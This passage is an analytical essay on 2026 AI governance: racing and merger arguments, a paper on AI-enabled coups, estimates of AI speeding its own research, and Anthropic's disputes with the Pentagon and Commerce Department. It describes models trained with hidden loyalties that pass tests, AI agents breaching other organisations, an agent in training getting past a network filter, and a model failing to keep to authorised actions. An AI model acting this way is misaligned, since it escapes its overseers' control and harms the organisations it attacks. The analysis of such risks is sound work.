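Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's wrongdoing. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives other people access to advanced AI, whereas a single project could keep its best system to itself. A single project would probably also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects.

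Careful design could help. For example, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But these would be policies, which someone could change. A company that would go bankrupt if it didn't sell its best models has a more reliable reason to share them.

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought concludes that it's very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. Its best guess is "probably net bad" because merging would concentrate power.

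Two of Forethought's assumptions look weaker than they did in 2024. It assumed governments could feasibly regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but by late 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI was complaining that its own pause had put it at a disadvantage. Forethought also treated separate projects as independent centres of power, although Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing. Having several projects may therefore provide less protection than Forethought hoped, but this doesn't make a single project safer. It may be a better argument for limiting suppliers' ownership of developers.

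Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether anyone should want to win the race to AGI. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers, so winning may be worth less than racers think. They propose international cooperation instead, perhaps with some deterrence.

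In the model, enmity is lower when the prize is smaller, because losing matters less to a developer if the winner can't dominate it. Leaders who describe AGI as a source of unlimited power therefore make the race more dangerous, whether or not they are right. Cooperation is harder to assess because, like a conditional pause, it works only if each side can check that the others have slowed down.

### How a small group could seize power

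Someone who took control of the most capable AI might not need to win an election or persuade an army to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. It starts from much the same point as Ball, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might lead the group that seized power. The paper identifies three conditions that would make such a seizure easier.

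AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak information or resign. If a president replaced them with AI systems that obeyed him personally, those checks on his power would disappear, even if he made each replacement to save money.

An insider at a developer might also hide a model's loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test but secretly serve him. If the army, the police and the tax office later bought systems based on that model, all three would be using AI that secretly served the insider. AI systems that help build their successors might pass the loyalty on, so a few people could corrupt a whole series of models by altering one.

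The third condition is exclusive access. A small group that had far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan, hack its opponents' systems, or design weapons before anyone could respond. This condition is the easiest to see today, because AI companies already use models that nobody outside can use. In its note on a single project, Forethought argues that merging projects would make exclusive access easier to keep and hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

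Their safeguards address each condition. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, seize power illegitimately, and would publish these rules. Independent auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and strong internal security would stop anyone from altering a model without colleagues noticing. To prevent exclusive access, developers would share information about their systems' abilities and give several parties, such as different branches of government, access to the systems. Governments could also buy AI from more than one supplier.

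These safeguards have drawbacks. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, wider access is a bad way to protect democracy. Access for a few legislators, judges and auditors would be a reasonable compromise, though whoever chose these people would have a good deal of power.

It may also be hard for an AI to recognise a coup, because both sides in a disputed election may claim to be defending the constitution. An AI that refused orders whenever it doubted their legitimacy might fail to help people in a real emergency, and could weaken the human control that companies say they want. The risk is smaller if the AI only refuses to take part and never acts against people on its own initiative. Most countries expect soldiers to treat illegal orders this way.

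Another objection is that the scenario is too speculative. AI can't yet replace an army, governments adopt technology slowly, and other countries might intervene. These are good reasons to think a coup of this kind isn't close, but they do little to justify delaying the safeguards, because it is much easier to agree on rules for military AI before a particular leader depends on it.

The most serious difficulty is that a chief executive who planned to seize power would be the least likely to adopt the safeguards, including outside audits. At xAI and Meta, nobody inside the company can realistically overrule the chief executive. This is the argument for making audits compulsory, and for having several developers with enough expertise to examine one another's models. It also applies to well-intentioned leaders, who lose little by accepting checks that would stop a dishonest successor.

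### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Exclusive access would matter much more if a small lead could grow by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. But the easiest discoveries usually come first. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining discoveries.

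They reduced this to a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

- The return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
- The extra research effort that one more point on Epoch's capabilities index brings. This is the number that nobody has measured well.
- The effect of better algorithms on the index. They estimate this at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

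The unknown number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. The researchers think the engineers very probably exaggerated, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near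 future.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, until late October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main estimate, that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By simple subtraction, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

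Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The lower figure may be because some of Anthropic's progress was catching up. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic may have improved less at messier work. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from released models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when METR adds unreleased models.

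Outsiders can't fully check any of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

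Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, which gives McCandlish's argument some support. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A company that decides what to withhold for everyone's safety can also withhold information because it is embarrassing, and only someone with METR's access can tell which reason applies.

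### How the two estimates fit together

METR found that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation seems to suggest that the feedback loop is still too weak to keep progress accelerating if everything except the AI stayed the same. Both can be true, because progress can be faster than before without continuing to accelerate. The studies aren't entirely independent, as Cunningham works at METR.

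*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which is the size of each improvement relative to the one that led to it. If each improvement leads to another that is 60% as large, a 10% gain brings further gains of 6%, 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25% including the first. If each leads to another that is 20% larger, the gains keep growing. The two cases can look alike early on. A company could pass the threshold between them before anyone noticed faster progress, or progress quickly for years without passing it.

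METR's interviews may be a better guide than its headline estimate. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At a gain of 15% per point on Epoch's scale, productivity doubles in about five points. If the two models were fewer than five points apart, these answers would put Anthropic above the threshold.

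But these estimates came from informal polls on Slack, and people are bad at estimating how much a tool helps them. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so an engineer who works 12 times as fast doesn't produce 12 times as much progress. If the employees really were 12 times as productive and overall progress only doubled, something else was holding it back. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

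Other evidence is similarly suggestive. The amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge each day has risen eightfold, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which the policy defines as AI roughly doubling the earlier pace. Anthropic had told investors only that it might pass the threshold imminently. Cotra, who also works at METR but not on this assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

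That extrapolation depends on the gains continuing to compound, which is the assumption with the least evidence. METR's estimate makes AI's contribution to AI research hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached self-sustaining acceleration.

### From a short lead to lasting dominance

Even self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily make a lead longer in time, but it could widen the gap in capability. Suppose two companies follow the same path two months apart, and each gains 12 points a year on a capabilities index, so the leader is two points ahead. If AI then makes both progress five times as fast, the follower still reaches each level two months later, but the leader is now 10 points ahead, more than half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences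 in power.

The lead would also grow in time if the leader improved faster than the follower did at the same stage. The leader might do so if it earned enough from its models to buy more chips, or if it kept its best AI research assistant to itself. Researchers changing jobs, hackers stealing its models, or suppliers refusing it more computing could prevent this. Anthropic is particularly exposed to a refusal by suppliers because it rents computing from competitors. Anthropic also isn't the only company with a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

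Acceleration may also stop before it gives anyone lasting control. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. A leader that reached such limits would slow down, and the follower would catch up two months later. Progress might also come mostly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly in the messier skills needed to run a company or a country.

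A short lead is therefore more likely to create a temporary advantage than a permanent one, but a temporary advantage could still be dangerous. With a large enough advantage for two months, the leader might disable its competitors' systems, put hidden loyalties into AI models that governments were about to buy, or help a president ignore an election. It could also spend those months testing its AI models more carefully. In the racing model, a larger lead always makes the winner safer, because the winner can use it only to take more care.

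## Disputes that tested who decides: the Pentagon, export controls and pauses

Armstrong and colleagues' racing model leaves out governments, but in 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic twice, for nearly opposite reasons. In February and March it blacklisted the company for insisting on limits to what the military could do with Claude. In June it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, apparently because people might get around their safeguards. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies paused some of their own work.

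### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's approval. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

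That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the law. For example, an agency might lawfully hold phone and travel records on millions of people but have far too few analysts to read them, whereas a model could read them all. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough. A better model would weaken that objection but make the concern about surveillance more serious.

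In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic dropped a different safety commitment, its promise to pause.

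Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

### The case against a company's veto

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". Amodei is unelected, and critics make much the same objection to every self-appointed steward of AGI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can tighten the law on surveillance, but neither has agreed to let a company add its own rules.

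In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. His practical concern is the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that has kept control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. If fifty drones were approaching a base, and software built on Claude could aim the base's guns faster than any officer, a commander who had to call Anthropic first might lose the base.

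This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But it doesn't justify stopping a bootmaker from using Claude. The argument also works only if "lawful" is enough protection. The executive branch largely decides for itself what the law allows until a court disagrees, so if a government wanted to watch its critics, its lawyers would probably approve it.

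### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
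| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the government retaliating for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, the government had to hear it first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to object |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The Pentagon's ban stands |

Lin had strong evidence of motive. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The memo described Anthropic as hostile and complained about its behaviour in the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The email was hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin ruled that the Pentagon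 could choose any supplier it liked, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it still wanted to work with the government on national security.

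The appeals court had already shown more deference to the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

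In September the court upheld the ban by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training Claude to refuse, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an important defence system might "fail to engage". Katsas cited tasks that Claude had already refused for government users.

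The judges disagreed partly about which kind of control matters. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government no longer claimed that it could. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority had a point, because a developer that decides what its next model will refuse has power that no contract can fully remove. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and would probably notice a refusal unless it happened only in rare circumstances. At least one set of earlier refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

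Both courts may be partly right about why the government acted. A dispute over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon itself stopped using Claude. But punishment seems a much better explanation for why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, and why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor's unrelated business.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the possibility that someone will "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that this covers training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had proposed training AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. A developer that followed their advice, and told the Pentagon so, might also count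 as a supply chain risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling lets the secretary make a contractor choose between accepting his demands and risking designation as a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that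 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the government has the more useful victory since, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, it only had to win once. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with several civilian agencies and its ordinary trade with military contractors. But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban on using Claude in defence work as fully in force.

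### OpenAI's agreement and the price of refusing

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing as an angry competitor, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had obtained. Hegseth's January order is better evidence, because it required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. OpenAI presumably accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected, so any limits on military use would have to come from existing law or OpenAI's technical safeguards.

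OpenAI's approach isn't necessarily worse. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it relied on a promise it couldn't check. A filter that blocked forbidden requests could be more effective. But if OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", the Pentagon could demand that it remove a filter that blocked something lawful, and OpenAI would find it hard to refuse.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which also lists a supporting brief whose signatories included Dean Ball. The employees had little to gain commercially by helping a competitor, though they might reasonably have feared that the government would treat their employers the same way.

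The refusal is some of the best evidence of Amodei's sincerity, because a chief executive who cared only about revenue would probably have signed. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the designation threatened far more. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about it, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Hegseth had named this penalty three days before the deadline, so Amodei knew roughly what he was risking.

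The refusal is limited evidence of what Amodei would give up. Anthropic may have expected publicity and new customers to make up for some of the loss, and Michael's email suggests that a compromise was still possible. Anthropic also wanted to keep control over the two specific uses of its product that it refused. The refusal shows that Amodei will give up money to stop other people from misusing Claude, but not whether he would give up his company's place at the frontier.

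### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's next dispute with the government was about foreigners' access to its models. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a more limited group. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*, that the order included its foreign employees.

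Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security without publicly explaining the threat, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could let people use Fable 5 for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It complied but maintained that the rationale was wrong (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*).

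The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. The government had let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 the week before, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do.

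Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). In the quoted statement, he did not mention whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness. The National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. For about two and a half weeks, the Commerce Department acted like a licensing agency for AI, but without published standards that developers could have tried to meet beforehand.

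Amodei wants a federal agency that can block dangerous releases, so he could hardly object to the government having this kind of power, but his plan would have tied its use to independent tests. The June order suggests why that matters, because the same administration had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, in what a judge later called retaliation. A company in that position can't easily tell a safety decision from a retaliatory one. There is no good evidence that the Fable 5 order was retaliatory. The concern was fairly specific, and officials withdrew the order once they had reviewed it. Still, published standards would have let outsiders check the decision.

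The Commerce Department prevailed, as Anthropic obeyed the order at once. The order appears to have done Anthropic little financial damage, because the company earned more in the following three months than in the first half of the year. Anthropic had little choice, so its obedience is not evidence of caution.

In both disputes the government wanted the final say over a model's limits. It wanted fewer limits when its own soldiers were the users and stronger limits when foreigners were. These positions are consistent with each other if the aim is national advantage, but they give little reason to hope that a government would manage AGI for the benefit of humanity.

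### What the pauses cost

Over the summer the companies began to stop some work voluntarily after a series of incidents. According to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests.

OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

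OpenAI went further in September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

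The August pauses are weak evidence of sincerity. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop and look for the fault, even if it cares little about humanity. Two weeks is also a short delay, like the one-month wait that both the careful and the careless developer would accept in the earlier numerical example.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had been preparing to release. Its complaint about losing ground suggests that the decision set it back, though not far, since it still had one of the top two models in November. Anthropic seems to have lost even less by pausing, since it released Claude Opus 5.5 about three weeks after announcing the pause.

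### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He proposed that developers first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that governments finally cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did, but made no unconditional commitment to slow down. Of the three steps, admitting evaluators affects its competitive position least.

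The other leaders responded with different levels of commitment. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Hassabis had already said he would support a slowdown under certain conditions. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If his account is accurate, Meta gave up more by delaying Muse than Musk did by posting his endorsement.

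METR's stay at Anthropic is the clearest example so far of what an embedded evaluator can do. It began about a month before Amodei's essay, so his pledge partly described an existing arrangement. A company that wanted only good publicity would not have invited METR's criticism of its August risk report. But Anthropic's redactions meant that the evaluators could learn a great deal that they were not free to make public.

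By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require outside evaluators. This would fix a weakness of the voluntary version, in which a company can end an evaluator's access as soon as the findings become embarrassing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Four days earlier, the appeals court had upheld his administration's ban on Anthropic.

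On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the administration sees advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security, which would fit its reasons for the Fable 5 order. Clayton would not be an independent referee, because he works for the president, and one of the main dangers of advanced AI is that a president might misuse it.

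The companies that signed the accord gave up little, and signing it reveals very little about them. Anthropic and xAI both signed, despite very different safety grades. A board committee is also a weak check at companies such as Meta, where the founder can replace the board. None of the accord's three main requirements limits how fast anyone develops AI. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

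The outside auditors could still be useful. The accord will have achieved more than METR's arrangement at Anthropic if auditors can examine unreleased models and publish their findings without the company's approval, but less if each company chooses its auditor and edits the report.

### Who gains from a slower race

Sceptics suspect that leaders call for pacing when it would protect their own position. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his essay, and that its progress had recently sped up. A leader who asks everyone to slow down at that point is asking competitors to accept the current ranking. OpenAI's call for common limits in November raises a similar concern, because it came after the company's own pause.

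Whether this suspicion is fair depends a lot on the kind of rule. Suppose the leading developer is at 170 on a capabilities index, a follower is at 160, and each gains 14 points a year. If a rule halves everyone's pace, the leader is still 10 points ahead a year later. If the rule instead stops anyone from going above 170 until the tests for more capable models are ready, the follower catches up in less than nine months.

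Amodei's plans include speed limits, which fit the sceptical reading, but he wants them mainly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where Anthropic may have the most to lose. Altman and Brockman instead proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people, which would disadvantage whichever company reached the limit first.

The companies' interests don't fully explain the replies to Amodei either. xAI and Meta were both behind, but Musk supported him and Zuckerberg did not. Musk's support is hard to interpret because Anthropic pays SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month for computing, but an owner who expected to win by outbuilding everyone would have little reason to endorse a slower race.

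Amodei could also reply that restraint matters much only when it comes from a company at the frontier, since hardly anyone would notice if a developer far behind the leaders offered to slow down. A leading company's call for pacing will always look self-interested, even when it is sincere. Restraint would count in his favour if it made Anthropic lose its lead, but none of the pauses of 2026 did that.
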